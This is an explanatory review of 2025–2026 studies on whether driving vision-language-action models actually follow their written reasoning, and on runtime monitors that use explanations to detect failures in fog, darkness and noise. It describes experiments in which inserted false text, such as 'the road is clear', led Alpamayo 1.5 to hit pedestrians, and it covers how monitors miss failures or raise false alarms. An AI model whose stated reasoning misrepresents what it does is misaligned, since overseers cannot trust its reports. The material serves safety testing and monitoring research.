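*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) tested whether changing a model's explanation changes its driving in the matching direction, using ORION and the two Alpamayo models in CARLA. On an empty street, the researchers replaced the model's text with a sentence about stopping for a stationary car. This shortened the distance that Alpamayo 1.5 planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 metres. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and one about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When they inserted the stationary-car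 sentence at every step of a closed-loop run, the car had travelled 20 metres less after 5.9 seconds.

ORION's text affects its driving, but not through its meaning. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text that put a pedestrian 10 metres ahead and recommended stopping, the car's average speed rose instead, from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second. They then took a text that recommended keeping speed, which ORION had generated while braking, and inserted it elsewhere. It shortened the planned path by 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 metres.

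*ORION* (2025), which introduced the model, described "surprising interpretability" and trajectories that follow the reasoning, and illustrated this with scenes in which the text and the trajectory agreed. Nguyen and colleagues show why such agreement isn't enough to establish that the text influences the driving. In their scenes, ORION's text matched its speed over 74% to 100% of the distance driven, because both depend on the same images. Alpamayo 1.5's text does influence its driving, but it matched the speed over as little as 13% of the distance on the approach to a stopped car. Alpamayo often slows to a crawl well before the obstacle, and its text still calls for slowing after the planned speed has levelled off, which counts as a mismatch.

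A model that follows its text will also follow false text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted the false statement that the road was clear, Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in all four runs and one standing in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car that filled the lane, despite the false statement. Without the statement, it stopped every time.

These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. Alpamayo learned from real camera images, so CARLA's rendered images may have given it weaker visual evidence. The scenes also had clear weather and no background traffic.

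### Editing the scene

The tester can also remove the object that the model gives as its reason, then rerun the model to get new text and a new trajectory. The edit must also remove the object's shadow, reflections and brake-light glare, or the model could still infer that the object is there.

Suppose the original text is "slow down for the cyclist". Removing the cyclist can have four results:

| | The car no longer slows | The car still slows |
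|---|---|---|
| **The text drops the cyclist** | The cyclist was probably a cause | Something else may have caused the slowing |
| **The text still names the cyclist** | The trajectory follows the images, but the text doesn't | Neither output depends on the cyclist's presence |

If the car still slows with the cyclist removed, the tester has to check whether the scene contains another good reason to slow, such as a red light behind the cyclist. Removing an object of similar size that the explanation didn't mention is also useful, because the editing itself could change the car's plan.

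Manalu and colleagues edited images to remove 157 objects named in explanations by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. In every case, the new explanation didn't mention the removed object. This is encouraging because it means the explanations respond to what is in the images.

The trajectories didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first generated a sentence about nudging right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it generated one about nudging left because of another vehicle, but its planned path barely changed. Manalu and colleagues give examples of this failure but no rate, so it's unclear how common it is.

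In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) instead added objects, using an image generator to insert hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes recorded in Germany. Alpamayo 1.5 responded appropriately in its text in 16.9% of scenes and in its trajectory in 15.4%, but it did both, with the two matching, in only 4.6%, or about three scenes. The text and trajectory responses thus mostly occurred in different scenes. If they were independent, both would occur in about 2.6% of scenes. The rates may be low partly because the images were artificial and the model hadn't trained on them.

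### Asking what would have happened

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about changes to the scene, without altering the images. In one example, a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the crosswalk and a van is parked at the side. The light is an active cause of the car's movement. The pedestrian is dormant, because one step into the road would make the car brake. The van is a distractor, visible but irrelevant. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such differences, including what the car would have done if the light had been red. For 1,000 of the altered situations, it also provides a reference trajectory.

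Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose models. Random guessing would score 45.8%. The general-purpose model Cosmos-Reason-2 scored highest, at 70.6%. NVIDIA used it as the backbone of Alpamayo 1.5, which scored 36.9%. Three other driving VLAs also scored below chance. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, so some of these low scores may reflect problems with answer format rather than causal understanding.

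Across the 13 models, scores on the questions had almost no correlation with trajectory error ($r = -0.1$). UniDrive-VLA had the lowest trajectory error, 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. When the prompt described a changed scene, UniDrive-VLA's error against the reference trajectories rose to between 2 and 3 metres. Some models kept their original path, some swerved wildly, and others stopped regardless of the question.

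Good answers are therefore poor evidence of good driving, though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation (the 95% interval for $r$ is about −0.6 to 0.5). The correlation also compares different models, so it can't show whether any one model's reasoning determines its path.

### Comparing the stated and planned manoeuvres

The simplest test, which needs no editing, is to read the manoeuvre from the text and check whether the trajectory matches it. Manalu and colleagues did this for every scene in which the stated manoeuvre was to the left or right. They counted a match if the path ended on that side of the car's starting direction.

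| | Matches | Share (%) | Median sideways distance between "left" and "right" endpoints (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93 | 7.06 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA recordings | 66 of 74 | 89 | not given |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46 | 0.01 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49 | 0.27 |

On these figures, a coin toss would predict where Alpamayo's paths end as well as its text does. But the endpoint is a poor measure of a small sideways move. On a bend of radius $R$, a car that stays in its lane for a distance $s$ ends up to the side by roughly

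$$y = \frac{s^2}{2R}$$

At 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 metres in Alpamayo's 6.4-second plan. Over that distance, a gentle bend with a 500-metre radius shifts the endpoint sideways by 4.1 metres. A nudge around a parked truck might move the car by only half a metre, and the car may be back in the middle of its lane before the plan ends. The test therefore counts a mismatch if the car nudges right on a left-hand bend.

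Alpamayo's stated moves seem to be small. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a study of runtime monitors, found that Alpamayo 1.5 rarely or never writes about nudging out of its lane. AutoVLA's endpoints lie 7 metres apart, which suggests its "left" and "right" mostly refer to turns. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, so its text and path may match because both follow the instruction.

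The 46% score therefore doesn't show whether Alpamayo 1.5 follows its stated direction. Even a model that carried out every nudge could score close to 50% if bends in the road determined where its paths ended. The scene with the truck does show that real mismatches occur.

A better test would measure the car's distance from the lane centre as it passes the obstacle. Alternatively, the tester could run the same scene and seed twice, once with "nudge left" and once with "nudge right", and subtract one path from the other. Suppose the path ends 4.4 metres to the left with "nudge left" and 3.8 metres to the left with "nudge right". The endpoint test would record one match and one mismatch. Subtracting the paths removes the effect of the bend and shows that changing the text moved the car 0.6 metres in the intended direction.

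Speed decisions are easier to check because bends in the road don't obscure them. In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) classify three-second plans by a fixed rule. A plan counts as stopping if its final speed is below 0.5 metres per second, as slowing or accelerating if the speed changes by more than 1 metre per second, and otherwise as keeping speed. By this rule, the decisions stated by MindDrive, another VLA, differed from its plan in 83.5% of Bench2Drive frames. On recorded frames, where they could compare both outputs with the expert driver, the text was wrong in 71% of the conflicts and the trajectory in 13%. For MindDrive at least, the trajectory is a better guide than the text to what the car should do.

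### Why the studies disagree about Alpamayo

Nguyen and colleagues say Alpamayo 1.5's text strongly influences its driving, while Manalu and colleagues say the two are weakly coupled. Chembu and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning in one scene and found no effect on the trajectory.

The strong and weak effects are compatible if the text matters more when the images give little guidance. Nguyen and colleagues used empty roads and rendered images, which would have given the model little to go on besides the text. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings of the kind the model trained on, and their scenes often contained a visible reason for the manoeuvre. The pedestrian tests fit this explanation, since false text overrode the sight of a pedestrian at the kerb but not of a car blocking the lane. If so, fog could give the text more influence just when the text is most likely to be wrong.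 Chembu and colleagues' result doesn't fit, because the path stayed the same even when they hid the images from the model, but it comes from a single scene and is weak evidence about the average effect.

The studies also differ in what they count as success. Manalu and colleagues compare the effect of the text with that of the cameras, so an effect of 19% looks small. Nguyen and colleagues test whether the effect has the right sign, so a reliable shift of 0.4 metres counts as a success.

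*Alpamayo-R1* describes reinforcement learning, but Manalu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both report that the public weights were trained without it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the weaker influence of R1's text to this. Results from the public weights therefore shouldn't be read as a test of the paper's full method.

The difference between R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 is harder to interpret. Manalu and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as the only difference between the models, but Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data. Any of these could have strengthened the text's influence. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues describe the effects on R1 as three to five times weaker, but their averages show that the effect of the braking sentences was about six to eight times weaker.

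Foutter and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning because they compared Alpamayo before and after it. An annotator judged the text of both versions on 200 samples. Trajectories often improved even where the text stayed the same or got worse. Better driving therefore doesn't indicate better reasoning, but the comparison can't show how much the text influenced the path because they didn't edit any text. Running Manalu and colleagues' five edits on both versions would show this.

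### Testing heat maps

A model without written reasoning needs a different test. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, worked with TCP, a driving network that uses one front camera. Inside such a network, many feature maps respond to different parts of the image, and an engineer can combine them into a heat map. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn added a term to the training loss that discourages the maps from all responding to the same place:

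$$L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{\text{positions}} \max_{\text{maps}} s$$

Here $s$ is the strength of a map's response at a position, scaled so that the responses of a typical map add up to 1. With two maps and two positions, if both maps respond only to the left position, the highest responses at the two positions are 1 and 0, and the loss is −1. If one map responds only to the left and the other only to the right, both highest responses are 1 and the loss is −2. Training lowers the loss, so it favours sparse maps that respond to different places.

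On one set of CARLA routes, the new model's driving score was 61.9, compared with 53.1 for the original. Red-light offences and collisions with fixed objects each fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre. Stop-sign offences rose from 0.09 to 0.14 per kilometre. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute this to the car's higher speed and to stop markings painted on the road that come into view late. On a second set of routes, both models had the same rate of stop-sign offences, and collisions with vehicles rose from 0.11 to 0.14 per kilometre, but the driving score improved by 12 points.

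The evidence that the maps became more interpretable is weaker. In one town, the highlighted area covered 30% of the pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights, up from 9%. However, only about 2% of the highlighted area lay on those objects in both models, so the highlighted area probably grew about threefold. Higher coverage alone does not show that a map is more interpretable, because a map that highlighted the entire image would reach 100% coverage without explaining anything.

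Mirzaie and Rosenhahn report only a correlation between interpretability and fewer offences. The same change in training altered both the heat maps and the driving, so the maps may not be the reason the car drove better. To test a heat map, the tester can cover a highlighted region, then an equally large region elsewhere, and compare how far the trajectory moves each time. Guo and Song did much the same with patches of dirt, but they covered road users instead of highlighted regions.

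### Rewarding consistency

One remedy for mismatched text is to reward consistency during training. Foutter and colleagues built Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that checks whether a planner's description fits the scene, its justification fits the description, its decision fits the justification, and its trajectory fits both the decision and the justification. During reinforcement learning, the planner earns a higher reward when Pinocchio rates its output as consistent.

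The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany for planners that started from the same supervised model. An output counts as consistent only if all five links hold.

| Reward during training | ADE (m) | Consistent outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 27.7 |
| Low trajectory error | 4.17 | 43.4 |
| Reasoning similar to an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5 |
| Low trajectory error and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4 |

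Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 points over training on trajectory error alone and increased the average displacement error (ADE) by only 4%. However, the figures depend heavily on one model, because Google's Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the final outputs. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

In the test with inserted hazards, the text and trajectory of the planner trained with Pinocchio both responded to the hazard and matched each other in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. Foutter and colleagues call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the counts are only about five scenes and three.

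They also prove that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness as they define it, so the tester still has to edit the text even after an output passes Pinocchio.

Such rewards may also make models worse at causal reasoning. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving VLAs with the general-purpose models they were built on. OpenREAD lost 2.3 points on the causal questions, while Alpamayo 1.5 lost 33.7. The researchers attribute the difference to reward design, with the largest losses where the reward ties reasoning to recorded trajectories. Four pairs are weak evidence for this, and the models also differ in their training data.

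### Building the decision into the planner

Zhang and colleagues' own model, Commit2Drive, feeds its stated decision into the planner. The language model chooses to stop, slow, keep speed or accelerate, and adds a target, such as a final speed of 5 metres per second. A lookup table turns this choice into a code that the planner receives along with its information about the scene.

A planner could still make no use of the code, because in ordinary training data the scene alone is enough to predict the expert's path. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their planner on several decisions for each scene, each with a trajectory that carries it out. When they left out these alternatives, the share of frames in which the plan did not match the decision rose from 2% to 25%.

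| | MindDrive | Commit2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Plan differs from stated decision (%) | 83.5 | 1.8 |
| Plan follows a decision imposed by the tester (%) | 27–30 | at least 99 |
| Car's actual movement differs from stated decision (%) | 69.6 | 52.4 |

The imposed decisions are the strongest evidence because they show that the decision determines the plan. But the car's movement differed from the stated decision in more than half of the frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to replanning. The model may plan to slow down over the next three seconds, then replace that plan half a second later with one that keeps the current speed. Each plan matches its own text, but a passenger reading "slow down" would often see the car do something else. The mismatch rates for Commit2Drive come from only ten routes. Over all 220 Bench2Drive routes, Commit2Drive had a driving score of 78.5, far below the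 best models.

Commit2Drive makes the plan follow the model's stated decision, but doesn't ensure that the stated reason is the real one. If the model outputs "slow down because of the pedestrian", the plan does slow the car, but the pedestrian may have had nothing to do with it. A tester would still have to remove the pedestrian from the scene and check whether the model's decision changes.

The design could also help a car adapt to bad weather. Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model's decisions with ones from simple rules, such as stopping at a red light, and the planner carried them out without retraining. A program that calculates the highest safe speed on a wet road could likewise tell the planner to "slow to 8 metres per second", though they didn't test this.

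### Reasoning that can be switched off

DRIFT drives almost equally well with its language model on or off, so it is unclear what its text explains. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues built a second version in which the planner receives nothing from the language model, and measured how often the text agreed with the plan on Bench2Drive.

| | Speed (%) | Steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner uses the language model | 93.2 | 85.2 |
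| Planner never receives its output | 87.2 | 85.0 |
| Same answer every time | 65.6 | 73.9 |

In the separated version, the text can't have influenced the plan, yet it still matched the planned speed in 87.2% of cases. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues explain that the model learned both the text and the plan from the same expert and bases them on the same internal image features. Connecting the text to the planner raised agreement by 6 points for speed and by practically nothing for steering. Agreement of 87% between text and plan therefore doesn't show that the text had any part in the decision.

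When the language model is off, the car drives without producing an explanation. Even the best-scoring setting runs the language model only on every second frame, so half of the plans have no explanation of their own.

The language model may still help in difficult traffic. On 15 routes with left turns across oncoming vehicles, running it on every second frame raised the driving score from 84.5 to 96.9. But the planner receives internal values rather than words, and ORION's response to shuffled text shows that such values can affect driving regardless of what they mean. Until somebody edits DRIFT's sentences and measures the change in its path, those sentences are best read as a description of what its image features contain. If a sentence mentions a pedestrian who isn't there, an engineer has good reason to look for a perception fault, but the sentence doesn't yet explain why the car braked.

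## Using explanations to detect failure in degraded conditions

An explanation with little influence on the path can still help to detect failures. If fog hides the car ahead and the text changes from "keep distance" to "keep lane", the model has probably lost track of that car. A runtime monitor, a separate check that runs while the car drives and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, could use explanations to catch such failures. Researchers have tried one monitor that detects changes in the text and another that compares the text with the planned path.

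### Explanations in fog, darkness and noise

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested the first version with Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes. They ran the model on the clean images and on eight altered versions: four levels of random pixel noise, two changes of brightness and two densities of synthetic fog, which they equate with visibility of about 500 and 100 metres. They counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed. They also measured how far the planned path deviated from the one planned on clean images, and counted more than 5 metres as an unsafe event. The table leaves out the two middle noise levels.

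| | ADE (m) | Explanation changed (%) | Path deviated by more than 5 m (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 | – | – |
| Mild noise | 2.01 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| Light fog | 2.06 | 16.9 | 18.1 |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 | 33.8 | 47.3 |
| Brightened | 2.06 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Darkened | 2.06 | 39.0 | 51.7 |
| Severe noise | 2.30 | 52.7 | 70.6 |

The path deviated by 4.1 metres on average when the explanation stayed the same and by 21.8 metres when it changed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also report a correlation of 0.99 between changed explanations and deviation, but this correlation is between averages for the eight perturbations. A monitor has to assess one scene at a time, and across individual scenes the correlation was 0.53, so a change of text accounts for about 28% of the variance in deviation.

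The researchers also tried cleaning up the images before the model received them, using six standard methods such as blurring and JPEG compression. The best one reduced the average deviation by 0.7 metres, from about 22, and none had a statistically significant effect. The clean-up seemed to help in scenes with a deviation above 30 metres and make things worse in those below 10, so the researchers suggest using it only when images are badly degraded. But this pattern could appear even if the methods did nothing, because scenes picked for an unusually large deviation will tend to have a smaller one on any second run, and the reverse holds for scenes picked for a small one.

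### Whether reasoning reduces the error

Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the average displacement error (ADE) was 11.8% lower with explanations switched on, at 2.06 metres instead of 2.33. The error fell most for lane changes, by 0.91 metres. It fell by 0.30 metres on clean images, 0.30 in severe noise and 0.20 to 0.25 in fog, so reasoning helped about as much in good conditions as in bad ones.

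Priyadershi and Frtunikj switched off Alpamayo-R1's reasoning by limiting the model to one token of text. The model had learned to plan after a full sentence, so part of the extra error may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing reasoning. They acknowledge that a fairer test would replace the sentence with filler of the same length. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that removing the reasoning affected planning only slightly in the models tested.

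Small differences in ADE deserve caution. At the second noise level, ADE is 2.07 metres in the main results but 1.97 metres in the comparison with reasoning switched on, although the settings should be the same. This 0.10-metre gap is larger than the effect of either fog condition.

### Counting the alarms

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever the explanation changes. The rates that Priyadershi and Frtunikj report convert into these counts, out of 1,996 scenes each:

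| | Events | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 375 | 295 | 80 | 66 |
| Light fog | 361 | 276 | 85 | 60 |
| Heavy fog | 944 | 566 | 378 | 107 |
| Darkened | 1,032 | 655 | 377 | 123 |
| Severe noise | 1,409 | 892 | 517 | 159 |

The alarm works best in the mildest conditions. In mild noise, it detected 79% of the events, and only 5% of the scenes without an alarm contained an event. In severe noise, it detected 63% of the events, and 55% of the scenes without an alarm contained one, so an engineer could not take the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety.

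The paper emphasises that at least 79% of alarms were correct in every condition. In severe noise, 85% were correct, but 71% of all scenes were events, so random alarms would have been correct 71% of the time.

Events would be much rarer on the road, so a larger share of alarms would be false. If one plan in 1,000 were an event, 100,000 plans would include 100 events. At the mild-noise rates (78.7% of events caught and false alarms in 4.1% of other scenes), the monitor would catch about 79 of them. It would also raise about 4,100 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

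### What a 5-metre deviation means

Priyadershi and Frtunikj say that a deviation of more than 5 metres is enough for a car to leave its lane by several lanes at highway speed. But their formula combines the distances at all 64 points of the path:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64} d_t^{\,2}}$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance between the two paths at point $t$. If every point moves by the same distance $d$, then $D = 8d$, so a deviation of 5 metres means about 0.6 metres per point. The average deviation of 21.8 metres for changed explanations is about 2.7 metres per point, and the average of 4.1 metres for unchanged ones is about half a metre per point.

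The other results support this reading. The average deviation over all comparisons was 10.2 metres. The mean distance between two paths can't exceed the sum of their distances from the human driver's path, a sum that averages about 4.1 metres here, so the 10.2 metres can't be a distance per point.

A sensible response to fog can easily count as an unsafe event on this measure. If the model plans the same route but drives 0.17 metres per second (0.6 km/h) slower, the car is 1.1 metres further back after 6.4 seconds and $D$ is 5.1 metres. When the images were darkened, more than half of the scenes counted as unsafe events, but the average error rose by only 0.05 metres. Many of those paths had changed without getting worse. The alarm detects changed plans, so a tester who wants to know whether they are dangerous has to check the paths for collisions and lane departures.

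### Explanations that change by chance

Alpamayo-R1 generates text partly at random, so its explanation can change even when the image doesn't. In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) ran the model three times on each of 100 clean recordings, changing only the random seed. In 88 recordings, the three explanations were not all the same, which means at least two of the three possible pairs differed. A new seed therefore changed the text in at least 176 of the 300 pairs (about 59%). Severe noise changed it in only 52.7% of the scenes that Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested with a fixed seed.

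Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the seed before every run and conclude that random variation didn't contribute to the changes. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't remove chance from the comparison. The software picks each word by combining a random number with the model's probabilities for the possible next words. A harmless change in the image can shift those probabilities enough that the software picks a different word, and the rest of the sentence then continues from that word.

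The path may also change with the text because of random sampling. If the software draws the action expert's starting noise from the same random number sequence as the words, a longer or shorter sentence gives the action expert different noise. The path would then tend to move whenever the text changed, even if the model had detected everything in the scene. A tester can prevent this by resetting the seed again just before the model generates the path.

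The random part of the path is large enough to exceed the threshold for an unsafe event. Mayumu and colleagues blurred and partly covered the front-camera images, then sampled two paths for each one. The average spread was 0.98 metres, which puts the two paths about 1.4 to 2 metres apart, depending on how they calculated the variance. Measured by $D$, two paths planned from the same images therefore differ by at least 11 metres, over twice the threshold.

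Priyadershi and Frtunikj did not rerun the clean images with other seeds as a control. They report that 98.9% of the changed explanations differed in an action or an object, so few were just rephrased. However, a new seed can also change the action or the object, so this result doesn't identify the cause of the changes.

### Working without a clean image

This alarm compares the explanation in fog with the explanation for the same scene in clear air, but a car driving in fog doesn't have the clear-air explanation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and don't claim to have built a monitor that a car could use. They suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a small program to predict large deviations using only the explanation's text.

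The first suggestion needs a way to ignore ordinary changes. At a busy junction, the right explanation may change every second, and the random choice of words adds more variation. Comparing only the stated action and its cause would remove some of this noise. If fog is already thick when the drive starts, though, the explanation may be wrong from the beginning and never change. A car could also run the model several times on the same images and raise an alarm when the stated actions disagree, but this takes more computing power and would not catch a pedestrian the model misses on every run. Alpamayo 2 Edge generates reasoning only when needed, so a monitor for it would often have no text to compare.

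Even a perfect text comparison would miss some changes in the path. When Mayumu and colleagues blurred the images, the path changed but the explanation stayed the same in 38 of 265 cases (14%). They call these silent failures, but without a second run on the unblurred images, we can't tell whether some were due to chance.

### Confident wording in bad images

A simpler monitor that only checks the text for signs of doubt fails with Alpamayo-R1 because the model's wording stays confident. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found phrases such as "since the lane ahead is clear" under both clean and corrupted images, and nothing in the text distinguished the two.

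The same problem affects general-purpose models. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) reports that vision-language models often gave confident driving advice when they received no image.

A model's internal probabilities might show doubt that is missing from its wording. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) tested this by adding increasingly thick fog to 1,000 everyday photographs. Five small vision-language models had to identify a marked object from four choices. Accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres. At 2 metres the models were guessing, but four of the five still had an average internal confidence of 68% to 84%.

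Adding a fifth choice, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", worked much better. The models chose it more often as their accuracy fell. The wording mattered, because one model was slower to choose a plain "I don't know". Developers could add such an answer to the closed list of decisions that a driving model learns, though nobody has shown that it works for models of Alpamayo's size while they drive.

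The heavy fog in Priyadershi and Frtunikj's study left about 100 metres of visibility, far outside the range in which Fauzan and Surya's models failed. The distances aren't strictly comparable, since Fauzan and Surya estimated depth from single photographs, but a test of explanations in fog should include visibility of 50, 20 and 10 metres.

For Alpamayo 1.5, confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, even in clear conditions. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* measured how well an uncertainty score, based partly on how much the image contributed to an answer, separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score's AUROC was 0.57 on questions from French driving theory tests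 and 0.52 on questions about nuScenes scenes, and fog changed neither figure.

### Comparing the explanation with the path

The second version of the monitor needs no clean image, because it checks whether the planned path carries out the stated manoeuvre. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum collected 150 explanation-path pairs from Alpamayo 1.5 as it drove through AlpaSim scenes rebuilt from real recordings. One annotator judged most of the pairs, and a second checked some of them.

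A third of the explanations were unreliable, meaning that they were false about the scene, recommended something unsafe or didn't make sense. Of these 50, 43 contained a claim that the images didn't support. Reliability depended heavily on the manoeuvre:

| Stated manoeuvre | Reliable explanations |
|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 61 of 75 |
| Following a vehicle | 40 of 52 |
| Searching for a gap | 6 of 13 |
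| Changing lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Yielding | 3 of 8 |

The last three are a car's most common actions in congested traffic, so a monitor that relies on the text would have the weakest basis for detecting failures there.

In 26 of the 100 pairs with a reliable explanation, the path contradicted the text or left out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones (3%). If the nine unsafe paths had fallen at random among the 100 pairs, a split this uneven would occur about one time in a thousand. The rates are imprecise, and they don't show how often Alpamayo 1.5 plans an unsafe path in ordinary driving, because Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety.

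### Why the lane matters

To automate the check, Yu and colleagues gave the explanation and the path to a language model, which scored their consistency from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raised an alarm. In one version, the language model received only the path's coordinates, measured relative to the car's starting position and heading. In the other, it also received the path's distance from the centre of the lane, calculated from a detailed map.

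One scene shows why this helped. The explanation was to nudge left around a trash bin, and the car did move 1.5 metres left relative to the lane, from 0.96 metres right of its centre to 0.54 metres left. But the road bent right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading, and from the coordinates alone the judge concluded that the car was going the wrong way. The endpoint test by Manalu and colleagues has the same weakness. In that test, Alpamayo's paths matched the stated direction only about half the time.

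The table shows the results for the 100 reliable explanations. The "rule-based" monitor matches phrases in the text to simple measurements of the path.

| Monitor and judge | Inconsistencies missed, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 17 | 13 |
| Coordinates only, Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 15 |
| With lane position, Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 4 |
| With lane position, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 7 |
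| With lane position, Qwen3.5-4B | 3 | 16 |
| With lane position, Jev 1.14 | 3 | 22 |

Some remaining errors came from missing information about other vehicles. A judge that receives only the car's own movement can't determine whether the car is keeping its distance from the one ahead. In one case, the judge mistook mild acceleration for closing the gap.

Speed also limits the choice of judge. Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities instead of text, took about that long to judge a plan. DeepSeek took 3.75 seconds and Qwen took 30. A car moving at 10 metres per second covers 37.5 metres in the time DeepSeek took. Yu and colleagues have no timing for Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge.

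Waiting for two alarms in a row removes most of the false ones. In 92 pairs with enough history, this rule cut Qwen's false alarms from 16 to 2, but it also caught only 15 of the 25 inconsistencies, down from 22.

For a car in fog, the greater weakness is that the explanation and the planned path can be wrong together. If the model no longer detects the vehicle ahead, writes "keep lane since the road ahead is clear" and plans to drive on, the path matches the explanation and the monitor gives no warning. The tests reasonably excluded unreliable explanations, since agreement with a false sentence means little, but no annotator can remove them while the car is driving. Eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set came with an unreliable explanation. Yu and colleagues also don't report results by weather, so the monitor's accuracy in rain or fog is unknown.

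### Monitors that ignore explanations

Many monitors work without text, including those that detect unfamiliar input by comparing the current camera image with the training data. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this with features from large pretrained vision models, and reports that they identify unfamiliar objects and lighting better than earlier methods. Such a monitor could detect fog even when the driving model's text describes the road as clear.

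Unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a bad plan. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested several monitors on nuScenes with VAD, a planner that doesn't use a language model. They counted a planned path as a failure if it was more than 2 metres from the human driver's path on average, or if it included a collision that the human driver avoided.

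| Information the monitor used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the camera features | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliarity of the bird's-eye-view features | 0.53 |
| The planner's internal values | 0.84 |
| Car's motion, route command and planned path | 0.90 |

Unfamiliarity was useless for predicting these failures. A small network given only the car's motion, the command and the planned path predicted them best, and adding the planner's internal values didn't improve it. The recordings weren't a test of fog, so unfamiliarity might still predict failures when the weather changes sharply. The network's AUROC of 0.90 also overstates how well it predicts failure, because large distances from the human path may be easier to predict from the planned path. When Advani and colleagues defined failure as passing within a metre of another road user, the same inputs gave an AUROC of only 0.70.

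An explanation monitor should have to beat this simple baseline, but nobody has yet compared the two on the same drives. Yu and colleagues compared their explanation monitor with two other basic alternatives. Their monitor, with lane position and Claude Opus 5.5, caught 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. A monitor that looks for unusual camera images caught 3 and raised 16 false alarms, and one that checks for road users within two seconds' travel caught 4 and raised 33. On a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the explanation monitor caught 7.

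Counting false alarms per plan can make them seem rarer than they would be on a drive. At ten plans a second, a false-alarm rate of 4 in 74 means about 1,900 false alarms an hour, though many would come in unbroken runs that a driver would experience as one. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore counts each run of alarms once. With one false alarm every two minutes, its monitor detected 34% to 54% of the episodes in which the planned path led to a collision. It detected 71% to 84% with one false alarm every 30 seconds. The validation recordings last only 50 minutes, too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour.

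### What an alarm should trigger

The right response depends on how often the alarm is wrong. In *Drive the Thoughts*, the threshold can be set anywhere on the judge's scale. These counts are for Claude Opus 5.5 with lane position:

| Alarm at a score of | Caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 or less | 21 | 4 |
| 3 or less | 25 | 17 |
| 4 or less | 26 | 50 |

Yu and colleagues suggest using the strictest threshold for a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and the loosest for a minor one, such as saving the plan for review. At a threshold between these, a car could slow down and stop changing lanes. This seems the most useful response in fog, because a lower speed helps whether the model has missed a vehicle or only produced an oddly worded explanation.

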